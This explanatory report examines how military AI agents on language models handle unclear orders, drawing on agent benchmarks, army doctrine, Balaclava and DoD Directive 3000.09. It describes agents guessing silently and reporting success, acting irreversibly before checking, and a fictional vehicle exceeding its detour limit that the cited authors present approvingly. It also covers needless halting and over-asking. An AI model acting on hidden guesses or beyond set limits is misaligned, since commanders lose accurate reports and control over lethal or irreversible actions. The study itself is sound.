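# Asking, halting and escalating when military AI agents receive ambiguous orders

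## What are the choices when an AI agent receives an unclear order?

A military AI agent is software that takes an instruction, plans how to carry it out and then acts through tools, sensors or other machines. The newest agents run on a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, so a commander can give them orders in ordinary sentences, which are often unclear. An agent that receives an unclear order can do what the words say, whether or not the result serves the commander's purpose (literal compliance). It can also act on its estimate of what the commander wants (intent inference) or ask for clarification.

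### How plain-language orders reach a machine

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. It becomes an agent when engineers connect it to tools and run it in a loop. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026), a design for the Brazilian armed forces, describes the loop as reasoning, action and observation. The model works out a step, queries a database or sends a command to a sensor, reads the result and adjusts its plan. It repeats this until it reaches the goal or needs a person to step in.

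In older military software, programmers decided in advance when a person had to step in, for instance by requiring human input whenever the system's confidence fell below a set level. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, points out that an agent built on a language model makes this decision itself. Even if designers write a rule about when to ask, the model has to interpret it. So the component that may have misread the order also determines whether the commander hears a question about it. This is part of Davidovic's case for keeping such agents out of some lethal work.

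The United States committed itself to military AI agents in an AI strategy dated 9 January 2026. In it, the Department of War (2026), also called the Department of Defense, set up seven priority projects. One of them, Agent Network, covers agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. The department also judged moving too slowly to be a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning a poor fit between what an AI system does and what people want from it. An agent that misreads an order is an example of such a poor fit. The strategy contains no guidance on what an agent should do with an order it cannot interpret.

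Agent Network has so far taken a fairly cautious form. According to the Department of War's launch press release, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds, and the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". If such an agent misunderstands a request, the commander gets a bad list of options but can still reject it.

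Software that gives orders to vehicles has less of this protection. On 13 January the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's link to commercial technology firms, offered up to $100 million in prizes for an "orchestrator", software that turns a commander's voice, text or touch input into action by a fleet of drones, boats and ground vehicles. In *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group, asked for plain language that covers effects, constraints, timing and priorities, instead of menus and programming.

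Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* (2026) reproduced two sample orders from the guidance to companies. The first, "Place crafts 1-5 in echelon left", is close to a code because it names the vehicles and the formation. The second tells the vehicles to hold position, save their batteries and "wait for further tasking unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". The software must judge what counts as a threat, and the order doesn't specify what to do once one has crossed. The guidance also requires the orchestrator to work over intermittent links and to show operators accurately how much contact they have, so that they form no "false assumptions of control". In the reporter's interpretation, a good orchestrator adapts its plan "without freezing up and asking the human for new instructions". This treats asking as a defect, a view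 that will appeal to anyone designing for speed.

The prize announcement describes the input as the commander's intent, using the phrase more loosely than the military does. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) cites Australian doctrine, which defines commander's intent as a concise statement of an operation's purpose, method and end state, meant to guide subordinates who have no further orders. It is a necessary part of mission command, in which commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and why, and let them decide how. An order to form an echelon states no purpose, so an orchestrator may receive many orders that convey very little of the commander's intent.

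### The bridge order

Suppose a commander tells an agent in charge of several drones and a team of army engineers, "Stop traffic over the east bridge until the convoy is clear."

The order has two ambiguities that are easy to miss on a quick reading. "Stop" could mean closing the road, with a barrier at each end and a drone overhead to watch for drivers who try to get round, or having the engineers disable the bridge by taking out part of the deck or blowing a span. The order also doesn't define "clear". The convoy might be clear once its last truck has passed the bridge, or only once it is out of range of enemy guns some kilometres further on.

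The rest of the sentence helps a little. "Until" implies that traffic will resume, which counts against explosives, although engineers can lift a section out of some bridges and put it back. The convoy's route would help more, but the order does not give it. Disabling the east bridge beforehand would be absurd if the trucks have to cross it, but could be sensible if they are driving along the near bank and the commander fears an attack from the far side.

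Literal compliance is often safe when an order has only one meaning, because the commander can predict the result. Here the wording does not specify a single action. A barrier and a missing span would both stop traffic, and the missing span would satisfy the letter of the order better. Human engineers might question an instruction to lay charges, but the drones would not question any instruction. A less dramatic failure is probably more likely, in which the agent closes the road, turns back an ambulance because it counts as traffic, and keeps the bridge shut all night because no message containing the word "clear" arrives.

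Intent inference would deal better with the ambulance. An agent that works from the likely purpose, protecting the convoy, could let through whatever poses no danger to the convoy, and would probably choose the barrier. But the same purpose fits more than one plan. If the commander wanted to keep enemy armour off the near bank, a barrier would be useless, yet the agent would still report that it had stopped the traffic, and the commander would have no reason to check. This is a silent guess, in which the agent acts on one reading of the order and tells nobody that there were others. *ClarEval* (2026), a test of coding agents on vague instructions, documents a civilian version. Told to "clean up" some data, an agent may assume that this means deleting incomplete entries and write code to do so. Silent guesses were the most common failure when the agent had only one turn to respond.

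An agent can infer a person's purpose more reliably when it has better evidence. *Masked IRL* (2025) studied robot commands such as "Stay away", which omits what to stay away from. It gave a language model a human demonstration of the movement and the shortest path between the same two points, so that the model could infer from the detour what the person was avoiding. When the detour went around several objects, the model was asked to list every possible meaning. A command can therefore remain ambiguous even with a demonstration, and a commander hurrying to protect a convoy will not give one.

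Asking could settle the bridge order in a single exchange: "Close the road, or disable the bridge? And who will confirm that the convoy is clear?" But a question can be too vague to help. Some agents in *ClarEval* noticed that something was missing but asked only whether the user could provide more details, which left the user to find an ambiguity they had already missed. Cars also keep crossing while the agent waits, and the commander may be out of radio contact or busy with the convoy. Agents can also ask too often. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) observe in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, a test of when software agents seek help, that an agent that asks fifty questions per task is slower than doing the job by hand. Stopping or asking when the order was clear enough to act on is a needless halt, the opposite error to the silent guess.

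### What makes an order unclear

An order is ambiguous when it has two or more plausible readings that call for different actions, and an order that omits something needed to act falls under the same definition. Trinh and colleagues built their test around a similar division. Their annotators took 300 programming and database tasks and planted 1,131 gaps in them:

| Kind of gap | Share of gaps | Example from the test | In the bridge order |
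|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 42% | Count the "quick pit stops", with no time limit given | No test for "clear" |
| Several meanings | 36% | List "countries in the Middle East", where people draw the region differently | "Stop" as closing or disabling |
| Contradiction | 22% | Statistics for northern California, with southern schools named | A standing order to keep the bridge open to ambulances |

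The annotators controlled this mix, so the shares do not show how often each kind occurs in ordinary work, let alone in military orders.

An order can conflict with another order or with the facts. An agent can find a conflict between orders by comparing them before it does anything. It finds a conflict with the facts only when it checks the situation, for example when a drone's camera shows that the convoy left an hour ago. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether agents know when not to act, calls these "conflicting constraints" and "conflicting evidence". An agent may discover the second kind only after it has done something it cannot undo. When told to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure, agents in the tests cancelled first, found no suitable seat and then reported the problem. Similarly, an agent directing military engineers could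 have a bridge demolished and learn a minute later that half the convoy was on the wrong side of the river.

Other gaps also become apparent late. Trinh and colleagues tested one model, Claude Opus 4.6, on a set of database tasks. Its questions covered 61% of the planted gaps when it could explore the database and the business rules behind it, but only 11% when it had just the written task. The drop was smallest for contradictions, since the conflicting statements often appeared side by side in the text. This evidence suggests that an agent that checks an order for ambiguity only once, on receipt, will miss many gaps.

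Simple checks exist for missing information. The robot-team interface in *Adaptive Obstacle-Aware Task Assignment and Planning for Heterogeneous Robot Teaming* (2025) uses a language model to check a command for required entries, such as a location and a delivery point. The model asks a targeted question about any missing entry before it tasks a robot. With the bridge order, a check like this would catch the undefined "clear" if its designers had included an end condition among the required entries. It could easily accept "stop", because that entry would not be blank.

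### Asking, halting and escalating

"Stop and ask" covers several acts that an agent can perform separately. Asking means checking with the person who gave the order what they meant. Halting means stopping or withholding the disputed action while the order remains unclear. Escalating means passing the decision to a human with the authority to make it, who may not be the person who gave the order. For example, if only brigade headquarters may authorise the destruction of a bridge, the commander who gave the order cannot settle the question by answering "disable it", and the agent has to escalate to headquarters.

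An agent can ask a question without halting everything. Closing the road is a sensible first step under either reading of "stop", and the engineers can reverse it, so the agent could send its question, then put up the barriers and hold back the explosives while it waits for a reply. *AgentHabit* (2026), which classifies how agents behave on everyday tasks, distinguishes agents that ask and wait from agents that ask and carry on, and has a further category for agents that state their assumptions and proceed without asking. In the bridge case, such an agent might send the message "Closing the road only, bridge left intact", and the commander would need to reply only if that was wrong. This is still intent inference, but the commander can see the agent's guess.

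An agent can also halt without asking, but if it doesn't report that it has stopped, it can mislead its commander. At the bridge, the commander would believe that the road was closed while cars were still driving over it. Liu and colleagues count refusing, asking and otherwise withholding an action as forms of abstention, but they give no credit to an agent that stops partway and says nothing. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomy in weapon systems, also treats halting and asking as separate options. It requires a weapon that cannot carry out an engagement as intended to either end the engagement or get further input from its operator.

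### Where the evidence comes from

Very little public evidence exists on how military agents handle orders like this one. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of language models in military decision-making, concentrates on the United States because the public record is fullest there, but even that record mostly covers strategy and procurement. The orchestrator prize should eventually produce better evidence. The department said on 19 November 2026 that it had advanced the programme, but Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that results will not be public until the challenge is complete.

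Companies are already showing products. NextGen Defense describes Fury, a system from the firm Scout AI that interprets spoken commands and assigns ground vehicles and drones to tasks. Scout AI's chief executive says it keeps the human at the centre, but that does not settle what it does when the human is unclear. Braga and colleagues have published an architecture but have not yet tested a prototype. Davidovic finds it uncertain how far militaries have gone in using language-model agents in practice. Analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, write in *Defining Autonomy* that nobody has yet fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy, one that takes a goal and works out everything else for itself. The agent at the bridge is a layer above the drones, in the software that assigns their tasks.

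Existing measurements come mainly from programming, database work, office tasks, search and civilian robots. They are good at showing whether an agent notices a gap in its instructions and asks about it, but much less informative about what happens next. In the test by Trinh and colleagues, the "human" is a second language model that has the correct answers, replies to any relevant question and has no other tasks. The test also doesn't include an enemy jamming the link.

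Hepworth and colleagues distinguish two kinds of knowledge about civilian robots, which is useful for sorting such findings. Some knowledge, they argue, applies to military use almost unchanged. For example, searching for disaster survivors is a lot like surveillance. Other knowledge doesn't transfer as well, as when a surgical robot moves from a civilian hospital to a military one with narrow bandwidth, delay, unreliable signals and staff under far greater stress. Recognizing that "stop" has two meanings probably belongs in the first group, since soldiers and programmers give instructions in the same language, while deciding whether to wait for clarification belongs in the second.

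## How do armed forces deal with unclear orders between people?

Military commanders explain the purpose behind an order so that subordinates can still act sensibly when its details turn out to be wrong. Subordinates tell the commander what they have understood and plan to do, so that the commander can correct any misunderstanding before anyone acts.

### When subordinates act without asking

The core of mission command is explaining the purpose of an order. The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019) traces the idea to Prussian reforms after Napoleon's victory at Jena. The reformers had realised that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. NATO has since made mission command its overall command philosophy, although Hepworth and colleagues cite research that found Western militaries differ considerably in how they apply it.

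In the American version, the commander writes the intent personally and keeps it to a short paragraph that soldiers two levels down can remember. It covers the purpose and the end state, and sometimes the key tasks. The Army prefers commanders to deliver it face to face so that subordinates can ask questions on the spot. At the east bridge, one extra sentence such as "I want the convoy safe tonight and the bridge usable tomorrow" would have ruled out explosives.

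The Army expects subordinates to follow their orders until they realise the orders no longer suit the situation. They must then act on their own initiative to achieve the commander's intent, and report when they can. The same duty applies when they have no orders or when an unexpected threat or opportunity appears. Before departing from an order, they consider whether the benefit outweighs the risk of disrupting coordination across the wider operation, and whether the action serves the higher commander's intent. If they have time, they contact the commander with a recommendation. If they are unsure whether to contact the commander or seize a passing opportunity, they should seize it, provided they can stay within the commander's intent.

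The U.S. Army also describes a course between asking and acting alone, in which subordinates, wherever possible, report what they intend to do and then do it unless the commander forbids it. An agent does much the same when it sends the message "Closing the road only, bridge left intact" and carries on.

This preference for action dates back to at least 1940, when the *Staff Officers Field Manual* required US Army commanders to report if an emergency or a changed situation made an order impracticable. Commanders who couldn't report were to act on their own judgement and their superior's known policy, then report as soon as possible. The Army's 1941 field regulations warned all ranks that inaction would bring "more severe censure" than an error of judgement.

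These rules mostly concern orders that no longer fit the situation, where the subordinate understood the order when it arrived and still knows its purpose. Someone who cannot tell what the commander wants is in a different position, because the commander's intent sets the limits of initiative and may itself be unclear. For that case, the U.S. Army's *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014) has a much simpler rule, requiring commanders who find a higher headquarters' order confusing to seek clarification immediately. The Army has since replaced that edition, as it announced in *New and updated field manuals aid commanders, staffs*, but Marine officers learn the same rule. Marine Corps University's *2-36 HHQ Guidance*, part of a planning course, directs them to ask at once and suggests asking liaison officers who know the plan.

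The bridge order was unclear from the start, so the rule about seeking clarification fits it better than the rules about initiative. But that rule is meant for planning, when a staff has time to write to headquarters, and the agent may receive its order when the convoy is already on the road. Designers who adopt only the doctrine's emphasis on initiative would be teaching the agent to guess what unclear orders mean.

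Commanders can also reduce guessing by giving subordinates less freedom. The U.S. Army lists legal and ethical ambiguity, the rules of engagement, training and trust among the things commanders should consider when deciding how closely to control a subordinate. It says, for example, that a river crossing may need tighter control, while a pursuit offers more room for initiative. A new AI agent with no record of good judgement would presumably start under tight control.

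Practice is less consistent than the doctrine. The Army admits that its earlier publications used "mission command" for a philosophy, a staff function and a system, which led leaders to expect different things from it. General Stephen Townsend, who then headed the command responsible for Army doctrine, said many soldiers found the idea "confusing or insincere", according to Joint Base Langley-Eustis. An agent trained on the manuals would therefore learn how the Army wants its officers to behave, which may differ from what a particular commander is used to.

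### Checking that the order got through

Armed forces have several routine checks for misunderstanding, and each catches a different kind of error:

| Check | Who speaks | When | Error it catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-back | The receiver repeats the order to the sender | At once | A misheard word or number |
| Confirmation brief | A subordinate leader tells the commander what the order means | Straight after receiving it | A wrong idea of the task or its purpose |
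| Back brief | A subordinate leader tells the commander how the unit will do the job | After working out a plan | A plan that would not achieve the intent, or a flaw in the commander's own concept |
| Request for information | A subordinate's staff asks higher headquarters | During planning, when a gap appears | A missing fact or a contradiction |
| Request to clarify rules of engagement | A subordinate asks up the chain of command | Before using force that the rules may not permit | A mistake about what the unit has authority to do |

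Read-back is also standard in civil aviation, where pilots repeat clearances and air traffic controllers listen for mistakes. It works well for headings and altitudes, but it would do little to clarify the bridge order, because the engineers could repeat it word for word and still think it calls for explosives. With an agent, read-back could expose a transcription error but almost nothing else, since software can repeat any sentence without working out what it means.

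A confirmation brief is harder to pass because the subordinate has to explain the order. In Marine Corps University's *8-23 Brief Purpose*, a commander describes using it to find gaps in the plan and discrepancies between the commander's plan and subordinates' plans. At the bridge, an engineer might say, "We're closing the crossing to protect the convoy." The commander would learn that the engineer understood the purpose, but "closing" could still mean putting up a barrier or removing a span.

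A back brief would settle that, because the commander can hardly miss the problem once the engineer says, "We'll have charges on the second span by two o'clock." The U.S. Army classes the back brief as a form of rehearsal. It needs fewer resources than the other forms and is often the only one possible when time is short. In *I Don't Know What I've Said Until You Tell Me*, published in Chief Executive, the retired major general Doug Crissman treats the commander's intent, the confirmation brief and the back brief as linked techniques. The link matters because a subordinate has little to explain back if the commander has never stated a purpose.

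Generals have also used letters to check that an order was understood. In April 1864 Ulysses S. Grant wrote to William T. Sherman that he should break up Joseph E. Johnston's Confederate army and damage the enemy's war resources. Grant left the plan to Sherman but asked to see it as soon as possible. Sherman replied with his plan and added that he would keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or Nathaniel Banks, another Union general. Grant could see from the reply that Sherman understood his own part and how it helped the other armies. The U.S. Army reprints the exchange as a model.

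Rules of engagement are the directives that set out when and how a force may fight. A question about them often has to go to someone above the person who gave the order, as with the authority to demolish the bridge. An agent could escalate such a question correctly only if it knew who holds which powers.

These checks do not have to take long. In *Planning in a Time Constrained Environment* (2025), Major Joe Perez of the Center for Army Lessons Learned gives the example of a fictional Captain Decker, whose mechanised infantry company must move in three hours. Decker gives himself one hour to plan. In the first five minutes, he confirms with battalion that he has understood the order. In the next 25, he drafts a plan and asks battalion for information his company cannot get itself. He finishes the plan in another 20 minutes and uses the last ten to issue his order. Before issuing it, he asks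 his leaders for updates, in case something they misunderstood affects the plan. Afterwards, he takes their confirmation briefs.

Decker's questions cause little delay because he and his platoons keep working while he waits for replies. An agent could do the same if part of its task is safe to start under every reading of the order. But Perez's example is a teaching aid and includes no data on how many mistakes such checks catch or miss. An agent directing drones may also have much less time than Decker's hour, perhaps only seconds.

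### The question at Balaclava

Asking does not help if the answer is as unclear as the order. On 25 October 1854, during the Crimean War, the British commander Lord Raglan was watching the battle of Balaclava from high ground. He believed the Russians were about to remove guns they had captured on a ridge below him. He sent the cavalry commander, Lord Lucan, a written order to "advance rapidly to the front" and try to stop the enemy carrying away the guns.

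The order did not identify the guns. Raglan could see the ridge, but Lucan was down in the valley and could not see what was happening on it. Lucan asked Captain Louis Nolan, who had brought the order, what to attack. By Lucan's account, Nolan flung out an arm and said the enemy and the guns were there. Lucan took this to mean a Russian battery at the far end of the next valley.

Lucan passed the order to Lord Cardigan, commander of the Light Brigade. Cardigan pointed out that the Russians had guns in front and on both sides. Lucan answered that they had no choice but to obey. About 670 men charged and about 110 died. Nolan was among the first killed, so nobody could ask him afterwards which guns he had meant.

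Lucan asked for clarification before anyone moved, but he asked a messenger and accepted a gesture as the answer. If he had said, "You mean the battery at the end of the valley?", Nolan might have corrected him, assuming Nolan knew what Raglan wanted. Sending back to Raglan would have been safer, but it would have meant another ride up the hill while the Russians took the guns away. Raglan later argued that Lucan should have read the message together with an earlier order to recover the heights. The earlier order was a reasonable clue to the intent, but it plainly wasn't enough for Lucan to understand the message from the valley.

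Cardigan's objection gave Lucan another chance to catch the mistake. Cardigan had noticed that the order made no military sense, which is often the best sign of a misreading, but Lucan treated the objection as a matter of obedience. An agent could repeat either failure. If it asks about the bridge and a radio operator replies, "Just stop it, like he said," the agent still does not know what to do. It would need to recognise that the reply fits both readings, and that the operator may know no more than it does.

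### An unmanned vehicle gives a back brief

Hepworth and colleagues imagine these practices with a machine as the subordinate. They propose "meaningful human command", in which a human sets the mission and its limits and the machine decides how to carry it out. It would replace "meaningful human control", which they define as direct human oversight of a system's actions with the ability to intervene. They argue that an enemy can disrupt constant supervision, and that such supervision removes much of the speed for which militaries want autonomous machines.

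Their example is a fictional battle in which a soldier needs urgent surgery and anti-aircraft threats rule out a helicopter. The commander verbally orders an unmanned ground vehicle to take the soldier to hospital. The vehicle offers three routes: a fast one across open ground, a partly covered one that debris may block, and a well-hidden one that is slow and steep. The commander chooses the partly covered route and tells the vehicle to put concealment ahead of speed. It must report back if its exposure to detection rises above normal limits, and "notify me with a recommendation" if a detour adds more than 5% to the journey.

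The vehicle then gives a back brief confirming the mission, the route and the main constraints. In the US Army's terms, this is closer to a confirmation brief because it comes straight after the order, although the vehicle has already shown some of its planning by offering routes.

On the way, the vehicle slows down to raise less dust. This adds 2–3%, which is within its limit, and the vehicle informs the commander. Later, a fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7%. The vehicle messages the commander, finds that the message has not got through, and takes the detour anyway. The commander receives the news during the detour and approves. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that the vehicle exceeded its limit, but present this as the behaviour a commander would expect from a human team.

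Their story also contains an ambiguous order that they do not discuss. "Notify me with a recommendation" could mean that the vehicle should tell the commander and keep going, or that it should wait for a decision. The order also does not cover what to do if the message fails. The back brief revealed neither gap because it restated the constraints without working through what would happen when the vehicle reached them. Asking "If I need a longer detour, do I wait for your approval?" before departure would have taken a few seconds.

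Hepworth and colleagues use the story to reassess which principles of mission command a machine can meet. They start from Robert Bunker's 2020 assessment that machines could accept risk, could not take part in mutual trust, and could only partly meet four other principles: shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative. Hepworth and colleagues change all four to a qualified "yes". By shared understanding they mean a working model of the mission and its limits, and they allow initiative only within set bounds. They leave mutual trust at "no" because a commander can have confidence in a machine, but the machine cannot trust the commander in return.

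The upgrades rest on a fictional vehicle that was written to succeed, so they show what a capable machine might do but are not evidence that one exists. The "yes" for shared understanding is the least secure because, as Hepworth and colleagues observe, researchers have measured how well humans understand machines but have not yet measured or even defined the machine's side of it. Until someone does, a commander has no good way to tell whether a machine's back brief reflects a sound plan or only sounds as if it does.

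### What people bring to an unclear order

Human briefings can be short because so much is already agreed. Perez's captain gives his first warning in a few sentences because his platoons have practised the formation he names, so they know their places in it and which drills to rehearse. Engineers could give an agent the same written procedures, which would probably cover much of the vocabulary. But the commander would still not have seen the agent misread an order on exercise and learned where it tends to go wrong. Hepworth and colleagues therefore want commanders to train with their machines under realistic conditions.

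Subordinates also get to know their commander. The U.S. Army encourages commanders to spend time with their soldiers, partly so that the soldiers learn their commander's leadership style and expectations. Grant and Sherman had fought together for two years before they exchanged their letters. An agent could keep a record of a commander's past orders and corrections, which might be more complete than a human memory. The record would be less useful when a new commander takes over, but people have this problem too. When units regroup quickly in a large war, the Army has staffs assume that new teams have a basic level of competence. Common doctrine and education partly justify that assumption. An agent has not gone through that system, so testing would have to justify the assumption.

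Personal accountability is harder to replace. Under US doctrine, commanders remain responsible for what their subordinates do, but subordinates must answer to them for how they use delegated authority. An officer who destroys a bridge on a guess can expect to explain it to a superior, and perhaps to a court, and so has a strong reason to check first. An agent faces no such consequence, and responsibility stays with people who may not have known it was guessing.

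Accountability can also discourage questions. Junior officers may worry about looking slow or disobedient, and the Army urges commanders to let subordinates share their views "without fear of reproach". An AI agent has no career to protect, so its makers could train it to question a general as readily as a lieutenant, but the commander would still need to find out whether they had done so.

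## What do weapons rules require when a system cannot act as its commander intends?

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, an internal policy that binds the department's own officials and commanders, says that a weapon must end an attack it cannot complete as intended or get further input from its operator. This rule dates from 2012, long before a commander could give an order to a language model. It deals much better with a weapon that runs out of time than with one that has misunderstood its instructions.

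The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Such a weapon may have no contact with its operator after activation unless something triggers the rule on stopping or getting input. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an analysis of the 2012 version, points out that the policy never required a "human in the loop", the usual phrase for a person who approves each strike. The 2023 version does not contain the phrase either, yet a defence official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* described the directive as maintaining that "a human operator has always been in the loop".

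### New limits in 2023

The Department of Defense's original *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) set only a time limit. Weapons had to complete engagements "in a timeframe consistent with commander and operator intentions". If they could not, they had to terminate the engagement or "seek additional human operator input" before continuing. The revised *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) adds limits on geographic area and "other relevant environmental and operational constraints", and replaces "seek" with "obtain".

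Suppose the commander at the east bridge also has an armed drone, and tells it to attack enemy armour that comes within two kilometres of the bridge in the next thirty minutes. If the drone follows a tank five kilometres down the road in the first ten minutes, it does not break the 2012 rule. Under the 2023 rule, it must stop the attack or get an operator's input, because it can no longer complete the attack inside the area.

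Scharre (2023) concludes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that the department now "cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography". He led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, which gives his reading some authority. But the directive sets no maximum time or area. The limits only have to match what commanders and operators intend, and a commander could intend a patrol of several weeks over a large stretch of sea.

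In Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role* (2023), Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official responsible for the revision, said one aim was to make the language clearer so that people inside and outside the Pentagon would understand the policy the same way. The new limits may partly put in writing what officials already expected.

Scharre does not comment on the change from "seek" to "obtain", but it matters for an agent with a question. Under the 2012 wording, a weapon that sent a question and carried on without a reply had arguably complied, since it had sought input before continuing. Under the 2023 wording, it needs the reply and cannot treat silence as permission.

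The department also loosened the policy in 2023 by replacing the 2012 demand that testing and training "ensure" that weapons behaved this way with a demand that they "provide sufficient confidence". Scharre calls this a softer requirement. It is also more realistic, since no test programme can guarantee what a complex weapon will do. The directive gives no figure for sufficient confidence, but it makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

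### When a misread order escapes the rule

The duty to stop or get input begins when a weapon cannot complete an engagement within its limits. This is easy to apply if the drone at the bridge spots a tank with one minute left and needs three minutes to reach it, but much harder if the drone misunderstands its order. The commander's order does not specify whether "armour" includes an armoured recovery vehicle towing a damaged truck, or whether a tank parked near the bridge is "approaching". The drone might choose one reading and attack in the tenth minute, a kilometre from the bridge. Because it would still be within its time and area limits, nothing would have prompted it to stop or ask.

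The phrase "consistent with commander and operator intentions" could describe the limits or, on a stricter interpretation, the whole engagement. Under the stricter interpretation, the drone should have stopped, because attacking a vehicle that the commander wanted left alone is not consistent with those intentions. But the drone could do so only if it detected that it might have misunderstood, and the directive does not explicitly require it to check. The rule can therefore fail to prevent the drone from guessing without asking under either interpretation.

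Under the directive, the result of such a mistake is an "unintended engagement", which means the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. Designers must reduce the probability and consequences of failures that lead to one. The directive counts human error and "faulty human-machine interaction" as failures, and a misread order would probably be one or the other. This requirement gives designers a general reason to build an agent that asks for clarification, but it does not specify when the agent should ask.

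The directive also gives designers a reason not to make systems halt too readily. Under a sentence added to the definition in 2023, minimising failure does not mean "achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". The department accepts some risk of error in exchange for weapons that carry out their missions, so a designer whose drone halted at every small doubt could not claim that the directive required it.

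The glossary defines neither "terminate" nor "engagement". Since the duty is to terminate the engagement rather than the mission, a drone could presumably break off its attack on one tank, keep patrolling and attack another later. For a missile already in flight, designers would have to decide whether terminating means steering away or self-destructing, and when it is too late to do either.

The directive also does not specify how long a weapon should wait for its operator's input. A weapon that has requested input cannot continue the engagement until it receives it, but it could keep tracking the target for ten seconds or ten minutes before breaking off. The commander's time limit may not help, because its expiry may be the reason for the request.

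The person who answers must be an operator, which the directive defines as someone who operates a platform or weapon system. The rule protects both the commander's and the operator's intentions but requires input only from the operator, who may know no more about the commander's wishes than Captain Nolan did at Balaclava. The input doesn't have to resolve the doubt, so a reply of "continue" would be enough.

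The directive also does not require a weapon to identify who has the authority to decide. Operators must follow the rules of engagement, so if a decision belongs to a higher headquarters, the operator is responsible for referring it there.

### What happened to the rule on lost communications

The 2012 directive had a separate rule for semi-autonomous weapons, which are meant to attack only targets that an operator has selected. Designers had to ensure that such weapons on unmanned platforms would not select and engage new targets if communications degraded or failed. For example, if an operator had selected a tank before the enemy jammed the link, the drone could still attack that tank but could not choose another and attack it.

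The 2023 directive drops this rule, but its definitions preserve some of the effect. A drone meant to choose its own targets when the link fails has an autonomous mode of operation, and the department generally requires senior officials to review such weapons. The practical change may therefore be fairly small for drones whose makers openly plan for this behavior.

Losing the explicit rule matters more when a weapon that has lost its communications link chooses a new target by accident. In 2012 the department specifically told designers to prevent this. It now falls under the general duty to minimise failures, whose listed causes include jamming and degraded communications. The explicit rule was also easier to test, because an evaluator could cut the link and watch whether the weapon chose a new target.

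### Which systems the directive covers

Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. At the development stage, they must verify that the design lets the weapon stop or get input. Some weapons, such as supervised systems that defend a crewed ship against a mass missile attack, can skip the senior review but must still comply with the underlying rule.

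In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review. The waiver does not cover the rule on stopping or getting input, which is in a different part of the directive, but it does remove the senior officials' check that a weapon follows that rule. The directive's 2012 version excluded a weapon's legal review from the waiver. The 2023 version drops that exception from the waiver provision but separately requires the armed services to carry out legal reviews.

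The public cannot easily find out how these rules work in practice. In DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, Brandi Vincent describes the Pentagon as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive and about specific weapons in the review process.

Both versions of the directive exclude autonomous cyber capabilities. If an agent at the bridge stopped the traffic by breaking into the city's signalling network, the directive would not require it to halt or ask anyone, even if the signals also controlled a railway crossing. The directive also excludes unarmed platforms, such as a surveillance drone watching the barriers.

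It is less clear whether the directive covers planning and targeting software. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions such as cueing targets to an operator and prioritizing selected targets, so it covers software that performs these functions inside a weapon. It probably does not cover the same software on a headquarters computer, because it excludes systems that are not weapon systems. The directive leaves the definition of "weapon system" to the department's general dictionary of military terms.

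This gap could matter for the orchestrators described earlier, which turn a commander's plain language into tasks for a fleet. An orchestrator might misread "stop traffic" as an order for an armed drone to fire on vehicles, then send the drone a precise target and a time limit. The drone can carry out this order, so nothing would prompt it to stop or ask. The error occurred in the orchestrator, which the department might not regard as part of the weapon.

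CSIS argues for closing the gap by treating the AI-enabled kill chain as a weapon system, including the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers to update the existing definitions and considers the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means a critical gap. Either approach could bring an orchestrator under the directive. But a wider definition would also make the department review more ordinary planning software, and a tool that only schedules fuel deliveries does not need the same scrutiny as one that chooses targets.

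### The update due in September 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered a new version of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days to issue it and called for a review every year after that. The new version is supposed to account for rapid changes in AI and ensure the "deliberate adoption" of systems that respect the chain of command. The memorandum also tells agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", so it is hard to predict whether the rule on stopping or getting input would become stricter or looser.

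The memorandum requires military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action. Such control depends on a person noticing a problem, whereas an agent that asks about an unclear order can reveal the problem before it acts. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that the memorandum places accountability for the use of AI within the military chain of command rather than with an outside regulator.

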